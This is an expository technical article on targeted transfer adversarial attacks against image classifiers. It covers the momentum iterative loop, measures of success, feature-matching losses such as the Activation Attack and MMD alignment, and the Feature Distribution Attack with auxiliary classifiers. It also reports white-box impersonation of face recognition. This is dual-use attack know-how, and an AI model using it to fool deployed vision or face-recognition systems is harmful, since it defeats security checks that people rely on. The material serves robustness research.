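# Feature-space losses for targeted adversarial transfer, and the cost of auxiliary classifiers

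## Targeted transfer attacks and how their success is measured

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Such images often fool classifiers other than the one they were made on, a property called transferability. Transfer attacks rely on this. The attacker makes the altered image on their own model, the surrogate model, and then shows it to a model they cannot inspect, the victim model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim outputs the specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, the target class.

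Many of these attacks push the surrogate's final output towards the target class. Others work on the surrogate's intermediate layers, assuming that different networks learn similar features there. Because intermediate layers carry no class labels, the strongest early attacks of this kind trained a small extra network, called an auxiliary classifier, for every target class at every layer they attacked. Training these classifiers takes labelled data and computing time.

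### The attacker's problem

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, sort attacks by what the attacker can get from the victim model. A white-box attacker has full access, including the weights and gradients. Some black-box attackers can send images to the victim and use the scores it returns, or only the label, to guide their search. A transfer attacker sends the victim nothing until the image is finished, and works with a surrogate model instead. In most experiments, the surrogate learned the same classes as the victim from the same kind of data.

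A classifier of this sort passes the image through a series of layers. Each intermediate layer produces a feature map, an array of activations with a number of channels and, within each channel, a grid of spatial positions. The last layer gives every class $j$ a score $z_j$, the logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

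The usual objective for a targeted attack is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_{y^*}$, where $p_{y^*}$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the target class $y^*$. The loss falls towards zero as this probability approaches 1. Cross-entropy is an output-space loss, meaning that it is computed from logits or probabilities, while a feature-space loss is computed from feature maps.

To keep the change hard to see, the attacker accepts a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A common budget is 16/255, which lets every colour value in the image move up or down by 16 of its 255 steps, about 6% of the range. With $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the altered one and $J$ for the loss on the surrogate, the task is

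$$\min_{x'} \; J(x', y^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where the norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ picks out the largest change to any single value. The victim appears nowhere in this problem, which is why an excellent solution to it can still fail.

### The momentum iterative loop

The fastest attack computes the gradient of the loss once and takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. Taking many small steps works better on the surrogate but can work worse on other models. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) ran untargeted attacks using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the victim. A single step fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the victim on 28.2%. Ten small steps fooled the surrogate on every image but the victim on only 22.8%. They suggest that greedy small steps exploit peculiarities of the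 surrogate's loss that other models don't share, much as a model can overfit its training data.

They addressed this by adding momentum, so that each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one. With momentum, the success rate stayed at 100% on the surrogate and rose to 48.8% on the victim. The method also won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. One iteration of the targeted version goes as follows.

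1. Gradient: feed the current image $x_i$ to the surrogate and compute $\nabla_x J(x_i, y^*)$, the direction in pixel space in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Normalisation: divide the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, because its size varies a good deal from one iteration to the next.
3. Accumulation: add the result to the running total $g_i$, after multiplying the old total by a decay factor $\mu$.
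4. Sign: keep only the plus or minus sign of each entry of the total, and move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ the opposite way.
5. Clipping: pull back any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original or out of the valid pixel range.

In symbols:

$$g_{i+1} = \mu\, g_i + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_i, y^*)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_i, y^*)\|_1}, \qquad x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1})\big\}$$

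The minus sign makes the attack targeted because the step then lowers the loss for the chosen class. An untargeted attack uses the true class in the formula and adds the step. Dong and colleagues found that $\mu = 1$ worked about best. With that value, $g$ is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

They also set $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ iterations, so the steps could never add up to more than the budget. Newer work uses far more iterations. For targeted attacks, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues takes 300 steps of 1.6/255, which would total thirty times the budget if every step pointed the same way, so clipping is needed to keep the perturbation within the budget.

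Iterative attacks on feature maps and on the output both keep this loop and change the loss $J$. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues built an early targeted attack on features in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They replaced the cross-entropy with a distance between two feature maps and kept the momentum and the sign step.

Many later attacks use two additions to the loop. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first, input diversity. At each iteration, with some probability (one half in the paper's experiments), the attacker resizes the image at random and pads it with zeros before computing the gradient. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, so it depends less on quirks of the surrogate.

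The second, translation smoothing, is meant to find one perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels in any direction. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, so Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, blur the gradient of the unshifted image with a small kernel. This gives nearly the same result as long as the network responds similarly to slightly shifted images.

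### Why one chosen class is hard to hit

Most of these experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any of the 999 wrong classes, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the one the attacker chose.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, were the first to measure the difference between untargeted and targeted transfer on networks of this size. They took 100 images that five networks all classified correctly, used each network in turn as the surrogate for the attack, and tested the resulting images on the other four. The other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the untargeted images, depending on the pair. The surrogate classified every targeted image as its target class, but the other networks did so for only 0%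 to 4% of them.

Part of the reason seems to be geometric. Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish, moved away from it in a plane spanned by one network's gradient and a random direction, and recorded the label that each of five networks gave at every point. The region of correct labels had much the same outline for all five, so a step that made one network misclassify the image tended to make the others misclassify it too. Further out, the networks' labels differed. Each network gave at most 21 labels across the plane, so at least 979 of the 1,000 classes were absent from it for any given network. This is only one plane through one photograph, and an iterative attack can leave any given plane, so the result illustrates the difficulty rather than measuring it.

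More surrogates and a bigger perturbation budget help targeted transfer, but success rates can remain low. In the momentum paper, Dong and colleagues attacked six networks at once with a budget of 48/255, three times the usual one. The images hit the target class on these six surrogates more than 99% of the time. The rate was 11% to 18% on a held-out network with ordinary training, and below 1% on a held-out network trained on adversarial examples. Untargeted attacks in the same paper fooled an ordinary held-out network on 70% to 88% of images, with only three surrogates and a budget of 16/255.

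Those targeted attacks ran for only 20 iterations, which later work found too few, but the gap persists with longer runs. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, ran their attacks for 300 iterations on four surrogates and sent 100 of the resulting images to Google's commercial image-recognition service. The best of their three losses removed the true class from the service's list of labels for 51% of images and added the target class, or something close to it in meaning, for 18%. Counting any appearance of the target on the list is lenient, since the list can hold up to ten labels.

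### Three ways to count

Inkawhich and colleagues define measures of attack success, assuming that the surrogate and victim models both classify the original images correctly. In these measures, $N$ is the number of altered images, $f_s$ is the surrogate's prediction and $f_v$ is the victim's.

- The error rate is the share of the $N$ images that the victim gets wrong in any way.
- The targeted success rate is the share of the $N$ images for which $f_v(x') = y^*$.
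- The targeted transfer rate uses a smaller denominator. It takes only the images for which $f_s(x') = y^*$, the ones that already worked on the surrogate, and gives the share of those for which $f_v(x') = y^*$ as well.

Targeted success rate and targeted transfer rate can rank two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose an attacker alters 100 images, 20 of them reach the target class on the surrogate, and 10 of those 20 also reach it on the victim, while the other 80 reach it on neither. The targeted success rate is 10/100, or 10%, and the targeted transfer rate is 10/20, or 50%. Suppose a second attack on 100 images reaches the target class for 90 of them on the surrogate and for 27 of those 90 on the victim. Its success rate is 27% and its transfer rate is 30%.

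Which measure matters depends on what the attacker can choose. An attacker who must get one particular photograph past the victim cares about the success rate. If they have many photographs but only a few attempts, they can test each altered image on the surrogate and send only those that work, so the transfer rate gives the chance that an image they send will succeed. The two rates are almost equal when an attack nearly always works on the surrogate, but many attacks may not. Across seven loss functions that Wang and colleagues tested in targeted attacks, the success rate on the surrogate ranged from 14.2% to 100%.

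The names of these measures vary more than their formulas. Liu and colleagues call the targeted success rate the "matching rate". *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines "fooling rate" in its glossary as the share of images that the victim misclassifies, but its passage on evaluation takes that share only among images that had already fooled the surrogate. A reader who sees "success rate" without a definition has to check which images are in the denominator.

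### Settings that change the figures

Even with the same formula, two published percentages are rarely comparable. Four studies of targeted attacks show how far the set-ups differ.

| Study | Images | Budget | Iterations | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 100 from ImageNet | no fixed limit; typical change about 23/255 with one surrogate | 100 | chosen by hand, far in meaning from the true class |
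| Inkawhich and colleagues | 10,000 from CIFAR-10, 15,000 from ImageNet | up to 0.07 of the pixel range, about 18/255 | 10 | random |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,000 in the style of ImageNet | 16/255, sometimes 8/255 | mostly 300 | supplied with the images |
| Wang and colleagues | the same 1,000 | 16/255 | 300 | supplied with the images |

**Iterations.** Targeted attacks go on improving long after ten steps, so a short run can put two losses in the wrong order.

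A larger perturbation budget raises every success rate, but by different amounts for different attacks. Zhao and colleagues compared an iterative attack with one that trains a network to generate the perturbations, using ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim. At 16/255, the trained network succeeded more often than the iterative attack (79.6% against 75.9%), but at 8/255 it succeeded less often (37.5% against 44.5%).

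**Choice of target class.** Attacks succeed less often when the target class ranks lower in the predictions for the original image. The number of classes also matters. If a victim model erred at random, it would predict the target class in one of every nine errors on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and one of every 999 on ImageNet.

The choice of source and victim models may affect the success rate more than any other factor. With the same budget and 300 iterations, the same attack by Zhao and colleagues scored 72.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 9.4% from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, and 0.9% from VGG-16 to Inception-v3. Victims trained on adversarial examples are even harder to attack. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the best of the seven losses reached 63.7% on one ordinary victim, but none exceeded 0.2% on a victim trained this way.

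Liu and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues all kept only images that every model in the experiment classified correctly. This filter matters most for the error rate. The ResNet-50 that Inkawhich and colleagues used on ImageNet mislabels 23.85% of ordinary test images, so without a filter, an attack that changed nothing would have an error rate of about 24%. The filter affects the targeted success rate much less, because a model seldom mistakes an ordinary image for the target class.

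Wang and colleagues point out other practical problems with measuring success. Software libraries now ship newer weights for the same ResNet architectures, trained with stronger augmentation and harder to fool, so models with the same name can differ in difficulty. Some studies test altered images as raw floating-point numbers, but a real attacker has to save the image to a file, which forces the pixel values to fit an ordinary image format. Many recent attacks also average gradients over several copies of the image at each step, so attacks with the same number of iterations can require very different amounts of computation.

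## Matching the features of one target image

The simplest way to target a class in feature space is to pick a photograph of that class, the target image, and alter the source image until the two produce similar feature maps at some layer. This loss needs no class labels at that layer. The attack relies on the later layers assigning similar features to the same class.

### Origins in white-box attacks

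Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, were among the first to attack a network this way. With $f_L(x)$ for the feature map of image $x$ at layer $L$, and $x_t$ for the target image, they solved

$$\min_{x'} \; \|f_L(x') - f_L(x_t)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

with a budget of 10/255 and white-box access to the networks. On Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier, they took 100 random pairs of source and target images and matched the features of a layer near the output. The network gave the altered image the class of the target image in 95% of cases, although the class appears nowhere in the loss. On other networks the figure was 97% to 100%.

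The images did not transfer well as targeted attacks. Networks other than the attacked one misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually didn't choose the class of the target image.

Sabour and colleagues also ran the attack on networks with random weights. At the layer near the output, the attack cut the distance between source and target features to 12% of its starting value, both with Caffenet's trained weights and with random orthonormal weights. An attack can therefore match features that have no meaning, and a close match on the surrogate doesn't guarantee that a victim model will assign the target class.

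*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) replaced Sabour and colleagues' slow optimiser with simple gradient steps. Each step of LOTS (layerwise origin-target synthesis) computes the gradient of the Euclidean loss, divides it by its largest absolute value and subtracts the result from the image. The most sensitive pixel value changes by 1 on the 0–255 scale and the others by less, whereas the sign step in the momentum loop changes them all by the same amount. The attack has no fixed perturbation budget and stops when the image's features are close enough to the target's.

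The target in LOTS can be any array of features, including an average over several images. Rozsa and colleagues attacked a face recognition network that could identify 2,622 people, using the average features of up to 50 photographs of each person as targets. Starting from twelve photographs of other faces, they made the network output the chosen person in about 98% of attempts. They succeeded every time against systems that recognise a face by comparing its features with the stored averages. These tests were also white-box. *FAME* (2026) still uses the LOTS update to attack face recognition.

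### The Activation Attack

Inkawhich and colleagues designed their Activation Attack for transfer. Its loss is the Euclidean distance between the two feature maps at one layer:

$$J(x', x_t) = \|f_L(x') - f_L(x_t)\|_2$$

The attack runs the momentum loop on this loss for ten iterations, with gradients flowing back from layer $L$ instead of from the output.

The attacker chooses the target image from a small set of labelled images, with 100 per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for ImageNet. They pick a target class at random, then take the image from that class whose features at layer $L$ are furthest from those of the source image.

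Inkawhich and colleagues compared the Activation Attack with three output-space attacks. Of those three, the momentum attack on cross-entropy had the highest targeted success rate in every test below. The victim model is always a ResNet-50, and the Activation Attack uses the layer that worked best in a sweep.

| Data and surrogate | Attack | Reaches target class on surrogate | Targeted success rate | Targeted transfer rate |
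|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | Momentum | 99.1% | 42.5% | 42.9% |
| | Activation | 99.8% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | Momentum | 91.4% | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| | Activation | 99.3% | 55.6% | 56.0% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | Momentum | 99.99% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| | Activation | 20.1% | 2.6% | 8.6% |

On CIFAR-10, matching the features of one image beat the best output-space attack by 33 percentage points with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate. On SVHN, a ten-class set of photographed house numbers, the attack's targeted success rate averaged 10 points higher than the momentum attack's across five victims, with the same surrogate architecture. On ImageNet, the lead shrank to 0.3 points.

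### Why the lead disappears on ImageNet

The surrogate column shows part of the reason for the drop. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues report in their *Supplemental Material* that four out of five ImageNet attacks failed to reach the target class even on the network that supplied the gradients. They suggest that the attack moves the source image towards a single example and relies on anything near that example belonging to its class. This mostly holds with ten classes, but with 1,000 the feature space contains many more class boundaries, and ten small steps within a fixed budget may stop on the wrong side of one.

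Measurements of the layers support this. For each layer, Inkawhich and colleagues compared the average angle between feature maps of the same class with the average angle between those of different classes. They found that the classes separate clearly in the later layers of DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, but found no layer of the same architecture that separates them well on ImageNet. If the feature maps of dogs are scattered among those of other animals, moving an image towards one photograph of a dog may not bring it closer to dogs in general.

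Inkawhich and colleagues also blame differences between the models. They argue that the location of each class in feature space varies more between less accurate models, and their ImageNet networks made far more errors on ordinary test images than their CIFAR-10 networks.

The figures in the table suggest that both explanations are partly right. The momentum attack nearly always works on the surrogate, yet its success rate on the victim also fell, from 42.5% to 2.3%. A poor choice of target image can't explain that drop, because the attack uses no target image. But the Activation Attack fails on its own surrogate, which can't be due to disagreement between models. When it did reach the target class on the surrogate, the result transferred 8.6% of the time, almost four times as often as for the momentum attack. Only a fifth of the images reached the target class, though, and these may have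 been the easiest ones.

The ImageNet victim misclassified 80.6% of the Activation Attack's images, against 47.8% of the momentum attack's. The Activation Attack therefore changed features that both networks used, but it seldom made both networks predict the target class.

Inkawhich and colleagues proposed aiming at the average of many examples of the target class, as Rozsa and colleagues had done for faces. Some later attacks instead used a classifier trained on many examples of each class. Others, by Gao and colleagues, kept the single target image but changed how it was compared with the source.

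### Comparing features without their positions

*Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) argues that Euclidean distance is a poor way to compare feature maps because it subtracts them position by position. It therefore treats a dog on the left of a photograph as very different from the same dog on the right. An attack that minimises this distance uses part of the small perturbation it is allowed to rearrange features that already suit the target class. Choosing the target photograph furthest from the source image makes this worse, because if the source has a cat on the left, this choice favours a photograph with a dog on the right.

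Gao and colleagues propose two attacks that ignore where features appear in the image. Neither attack trains auxiliary classifiers, which the researchers consider an advantage over other feature-space attacks. Both still need 20 labelled photographs per class, and each attack uses the one with the largest loss as the target image.

The Pair-wise Alignment Attack cuts each feature map into vectors, one for each of its $M$ spatial positions. Each vector lists the activations of all the channels at that position. The source image gives the vectors $s_1, \dots, s_M$, the target image gives $t_1, \dots, t_M$, and the attack treats them as two unordered samples. Its loss is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which statisticians use to test whether two samples come from the same distribution:

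$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, s_j) + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(t_i, t_j) - \frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, t_j)$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two vectors are. The first term is the average similarity within the source sample, the second is the average within the target sample, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. If the two samples contain the same vectors, all three averages are equal and the total is zero. Every sum runs over all pairs of positions, so reordering the vectors does not change the total.

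Gao and colleagues also claim that rotation leaves the loss unchanged. This is true of rotating a feature map, which only changes the positions of its vectors. But rotating the photograph usually changes the vectors themselves, because a filter that responds to vertical edges responds differently to horizontal ones.

### What each kernel compares

Gao and colleagues tried three kernels. The simplest is the linear kernel, $k(s,t) = s^\top t$. The average of $s_i^\top s_j$ over all pairs equals $\bar{s}^\top \bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average of the source vectors. The other two terms simplify in the same way, leaving

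$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{linear}} = \bar{s}^\top\bar{s} + \bar{t}^\top\bar{t} - 2\,\bar{s}^\top\bar{t} = \|\bar{s} - \bar{t}\|_2^2$$

The attack therefore averages each channel's activations over all positions and compares only these means, again using the squared Euclidean distance.

The polynomial kernel is $k(s,t) = (s^\top t + c)^2$, and Gao and colleagues set $c = 0$, which leaves the pure quadratic kernel $(s^\top t)^2$. Writing out the square gives a sum of products $s_a s_b t_a t_b$ over all pairs of channels $a$ and $b$. This is the same as multiplying the matrices $ss^\top$ and $tt^\top$ entry by entry and adding up the results. The algebra for the linear kernel then applies to these matrices:

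$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{quadratic}} = \Big\| \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i s_i^\top - \frac{1}{M}\sum_j t_j t_j^\top \Big\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of an averaged matrix is a second moment, the mean product of two channels over all positions. On the diagonal, it is the mean square of one channel.

This result comes from work on style transfer, which gives a photograph the look of a painting. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proved that the usual measure of style, the difference between two such matrices of channel products, is an MMD with the quadratic kernel. The measure ignores position, which suits style transfer because brushwork looks much the same anywhere on the canvas. With this kernel, the attack in effect gives the source image the style of the target image, as measured at one layer of the surrogate.

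A feature map with one channel and two positions shows how the measures differ. Suppose the source image has activations of 1 and 7. Their mean is 4 and their mean square is 25.

| Target activations | Euclidean distance | Linear MMD² | Quadratic MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 4 | 4.2 | 0 | 81 |
| 5, 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 0 |

The first target has the same activations in the opposite order, as if the object had moved across the photograph. It has the largest Euclidean distance of the three, but both versions of MMD are zero. For the linear kernel, each average in the formula is $(1 + 7 + 7 + 49)/4 = 16$, and $16 + 16 - 2 \times 16 = 0$.

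Each kernel fails to distinguish one of the other two targets from the source. The linear kernel gives a difference of zero for activations of 4 and 4 because their mean is the same as the source's. The quadratic kernel gives zero for activations of 5 and 5, which have a different mean from the source but the same mean square of 25.

Gao and colleagues justify their loss by stating that MMD is zero if and only if the two distributions are equal. This is true only for the kernels that Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009) call characteristic in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*. The Gaussian kernel $k(s,t) = \exp(-\|s-t\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, the third that Gao and colleagues tried, is characteristic, but the last two rows of the table show that the linear and quadratic kernels are not.

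The quadratic kernel did best in most tests, whereas the Gaussian kernel should have done best if the attack worked by matching the whole distribution. When the target was the class ranked second in the predictions for the original image, the Gaussian kernel did worst of the three kernels for all twelve surrogate-victim pairs.

The tests of $c$ support the same conclusion. Expanding $(s^\top t + c)^2$ gives the quadratic kernel plus $2c$ times the linear one, plus a constant that cancels. With any positive $c$, the loss therefore compares channel means as well as second moments, so it is sensitive to more differences. Yet with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the success rate was highest at $c = 0$, fell as $c$ rose to about 1.3, and then levelled off.

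One reason may be that the guarantee for characteristic kernels applies only when the MMD is exactly zero; *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) notes that it does not cover small values. An attack with 20 steps and a tight budget is unlikely to reach zero, so its success depends on the direction in which the loss pushes the image during those steps. Gao and colleagues did not test why the quadratic kernel gives a better direction.

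Their other method, the Global-wise Alignment Attack, avoids the sums over pairs. A 14 by 14 feature map has 196 vectors, so each sum has 38,416 pairs. This attack instead computes the mean and variance of each channel and minimises the differences between the source and target values. Li and colleagues had matched channel means and standard deviations in much the same way for style transfer. Unlike the quadratic kernel, the attack's loss contains no products of different channels. For a map with 512 channels, it compares 1,024 numbers instead of 131,328 distinct second moments.

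### Results with random target classes

Gao and colleagues tested the attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. They used a perturbation budget of 0.07 of the pixel range and 20 iterations. The table gives targeted success rates for randomly chosen target classes.

| Surrogate → victim | Momentum | Activation | Global-wise | Pair-wise, linear | Pair-wise, quadratic |
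|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 7.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The quadratic kernel raised the success rate of the Activation Attack from 2.0% to 7.4% for transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Gao and colleagues claim a gain of up to 6.92 points over earlier attacks, but that is the gain over the translation-smoothing attack, which scored 0.4% on this pair. The gain over the momentum attack on the same pair is 3.4 points.

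The Activation Attack scored below the momentum attack on all twelve pairs that Gao and colleagues tested. These included DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, where Inkawhich and colleagues had found the Activation Attack ahead by 0.3 points. The two experiments used different layers, images and numbers of iterations, so it is hard to say which change reversed the order, but the small lead on ImageNet was not robust.

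The best test of how much of the improvement comes from ignoring position is to compare the Activation Attack with the linear kernel, because both use Euclidean distance and only the linear kernel averages over positions first. Averaging more than doubled the success rate for transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 and raised it by about half in the other direction. It made almost no difference for transfer from VGG-19 and Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121. The two attacks can also pick different target images from the gallery, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of position.

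Gao and colleagues also tried dividing the feature map into one vector per channel instead of one per position. This keeps the spatial layout within each vector but discards which channel it came from. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, this version did worse at every layer they tried. For these attacks, knowing which features are present seems more useful than knowing where they are.

The advantage of the quadratic kernel also depends on the surrogate. With VGG-19, the momentum attack slightly outperformed it on all three victims, though every rate was below 1.2%. With ResNet-50, the quadratic kernel stayed ahead when Gao and colleagues replaced the momentum update with three other update rules. With one of these, Nesterov momentum, it scored 6.2% on DenseNet-121, against 3.1% for cross-entropy.

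### Easy and hard target classes

A random target class may be close in meaning to the true class or far from it, which makes average success rates hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues therefore also chose targets by rank. They ordered the 1,000 classes by the confidence that a network gave each one on the original image, then aimed every attack at the class in a given place. The true class comes first, so rank 2 is the easiest target and rank 1,000 the hardest. These are the targeted success rates from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50:

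| Rank of target class | Momentum | Global-wise | Pair-wise, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.8% | 28.4% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 23.6% | 14.4% | 21.1% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| 500 | 0.9% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

The table leaves out the Activation Attack because its row in the paper repeats the Global-wise figures, apparently by mistake. Elsewhere, the paper reports 18.9% for the attack at rank 2 with the same pair of networks.

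The choice of target changes the success rate of the quadratic kernel more than twentyfold, from 38.0% to 1.7%. That is a much larger difference than between any two feature-space losses in these experiments. The output-space loss works better for targets at ranks 2 and 10, but the feature-space losses work better from rank 100 on. At rank 500, the quadratic kernel succeeds almost six times as often as cross-entropy.

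Gao and colleagues do not explain this reversal. They call rank 2 unrealistic because it is the easiest case, but an attacker who can choose the source photograph may well start with one that already resembles the target class.

Failures on the surrogate explain some of the gap at the easy ranks. Among the images that reached the target class on the surrogate, the quadratic kernel's transfer rate rises above cross-entropy's at rank 10 (26.0% against 23.6%) but is still lower at rank 2 (44.9% against 52.8%).

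Such failures were common with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and random targets. The share of images that reach the target class on the surrogate can't exceed the targeted success rate divided by the targeted transfer rate, because the images that succeed on both models can't outnumber those that succeed on the victim. For the attacks on DenseNet-121, this upper limit is 40% for the Activation Attack and 49% for the quadratic kernel, so even the best of these losses missed the target class on the surrogate at least half the time.

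## Training a classifier for each class at a layer

Matching the features of one photograph often fails to reach the target class even on the surrogate. One likely reason is that the photograph's feature map also reflects everything else in the picture. In a photograph of a fire truck, the street, the sky and perhaps a crowd all affect the map, so an attack that copies the map uses part of its perturbation budget to copy them. To avoid this, the attacker needs to know which features at that layer distinguish fire trucks from other things, but an intermediate layer has no class scores from which to work this out.

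Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, train small classifiers on the feature maps. Their Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) changes an image so that one of these auxiliary classifiers recognises the target class in its features. (The Feature Disruptive Attack in *FDA* (2019), which corrupts the features at every layer, is a different method with the same initials.) Inkawhich (2021), in *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods*, describes the Activation Attack as a proof of concept and the trained classifiers as a significant step towards making feature-space attacks work at larger scale.

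### The attack step by step

The attacker starts with a trained surrogate and a large set of labelled images.

1. Freezing: keep all the surrogate's weights fixed, so that its features stay the same while the auxiliary classifier learns from them.
2. Cutting: choose a layer $L$ and drop every layer after it. What remains turns an image $x$ into the feature map $f_L(x)$.
3. Training: pass the labelled images through the cut surrogate and train a small network $g_{L,c}$ to tell the feature maps of class $c$ from those of all other classes. Its output is the estimated probability that a map comes from an image of class $c$.
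4. Joining: attach the auxiliary classifier for the target class, $g_{L,y^*}$, to the cut surrogate. This gives a single network that leads from pixels to one probability.
5. Attacking: run the momentum loop on the joined network, changing the image so that the probability rises.

The last step does not use the surrogate's own prediction. The attacker has to train a separate auxiliary classifier for each target class at each layer. Inkawhich and colleagues tried several layers and chose the one that gave the best transfer.

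The auxiliary classifiers all have two hidden layers of 200 neurons and one output. Each input is the activation of one channel at one position, so nothing in the design makes the classifier respond the same way to a dog on the left of a photograph and a dog on the right. But it can learn to do so from training images that show dogs in many places. The Activation Attack has only one photograph to compare with, which leaves it open to Gao and colleagues' criticism of position-by-position matching.

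Only about one ImageNet image in 1,000 belongs to any given class, so on unbalanced data a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by always answering "no". Inkawhich and colleagues drew their batches from the whole ImageNet training set and describe them only as "unbiased". They give a fuller recipe in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), which extends the attack to several layers. There, each batch has on average 32 images from the class and 32 from outside it. Training takes 8,000 batches, with a learning rate of 0.001 for the first 6,000 and 0.0001 for the rest.

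### What "distribution" means here

The name of the attack suggests that the auxiliary classifier learns how the feature maps of a class are distributed, and so how typical a given map is of that class. That would be a density, $p(f \mid c)$, the probability of the features given the class. The classifier estimates the reverse, $p(c \mid f)$, the probability of the class given the features. If half the training images come from class $c$, Bayes' rule relates the two:

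$$p(c \mid f) = \frac{p(f \mid c)}{p(f \mid c) + p(f \mid \text{other classes})}$$

The output therefore depends only on how much more common the features are in class $c$ than in other classes. Features that are very rare in class $c$ still get a high probability if they are even rarer elsewhere.

Suppose a layer has a single feature, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in class $c$ and −1 in all other images. A perfect classifier assigns class $c$ a probability of 88% when the feature is 1, the most typical value for the class, and 99.995% when it is 5, even though that value is about 3,000 times rarer in the class.

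The attack moves the feature map to a region where the auxiliary classifier assigns the target class a high probability. Inkawhich and colleagues describe this as a high-probability region of the target class, but it may be far from the feature maps of any real photograph. The attack may still work, because the victim model is also a classifier that has learned to separate classes.

The notation can also be misread. Both papers write the output as $p(y = y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x+\delta))$, and a referee in the NeurIPS reviews of *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) warned that readers might mistake this for the surrogate's softmax output. Softmax probabilities for the 1,000 classes sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. The auxiliary classifiers are separate binary classifiers, so two of them can output high probabilities for the same feature map.

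### Three objectives

The plain version of FDA raises only the probability of the target class:

$$\max_{x'} \; g_{L,y^*}(f_L(x'))$$

Because the auxiliary classifiers are separate, a feature map can come to resemble the target class while still resembling the true class $y$. The second version therefore subtracts the probability of the true class:

$$\max_{x'} \; \lambda\, g_{L,y^*}(f_L(x')) - (1-\lambda)\, g_{L,y}(f_L(x'))$$

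Inkawhich and colleagues found by experiment that $\lambda = 0.8$ worked best, which gives the target class four times the weight of the true class. This version also needs a trained auxiliary classifier for the true class.

The third version needs only the classifier for the target class. It adds a reward for moving the feature map away from where it started:

$$\max_{x'} \; g_{L,y^*}(f_L(x')) + \eta\, \frac{\|f_L(x') - f_L(x)\|_2}{\|f_L(x)\|_2}$$

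The fraction is the feature displacement, the distance moved relative to the size of the original feature map. Its weight $\eta$ is $10^{-6}$, also found by experiment. Inkawhich and colleagues call this term "feature disruption", but they also use "disruption" for the rise in the target-class probability at a layer after an attack.

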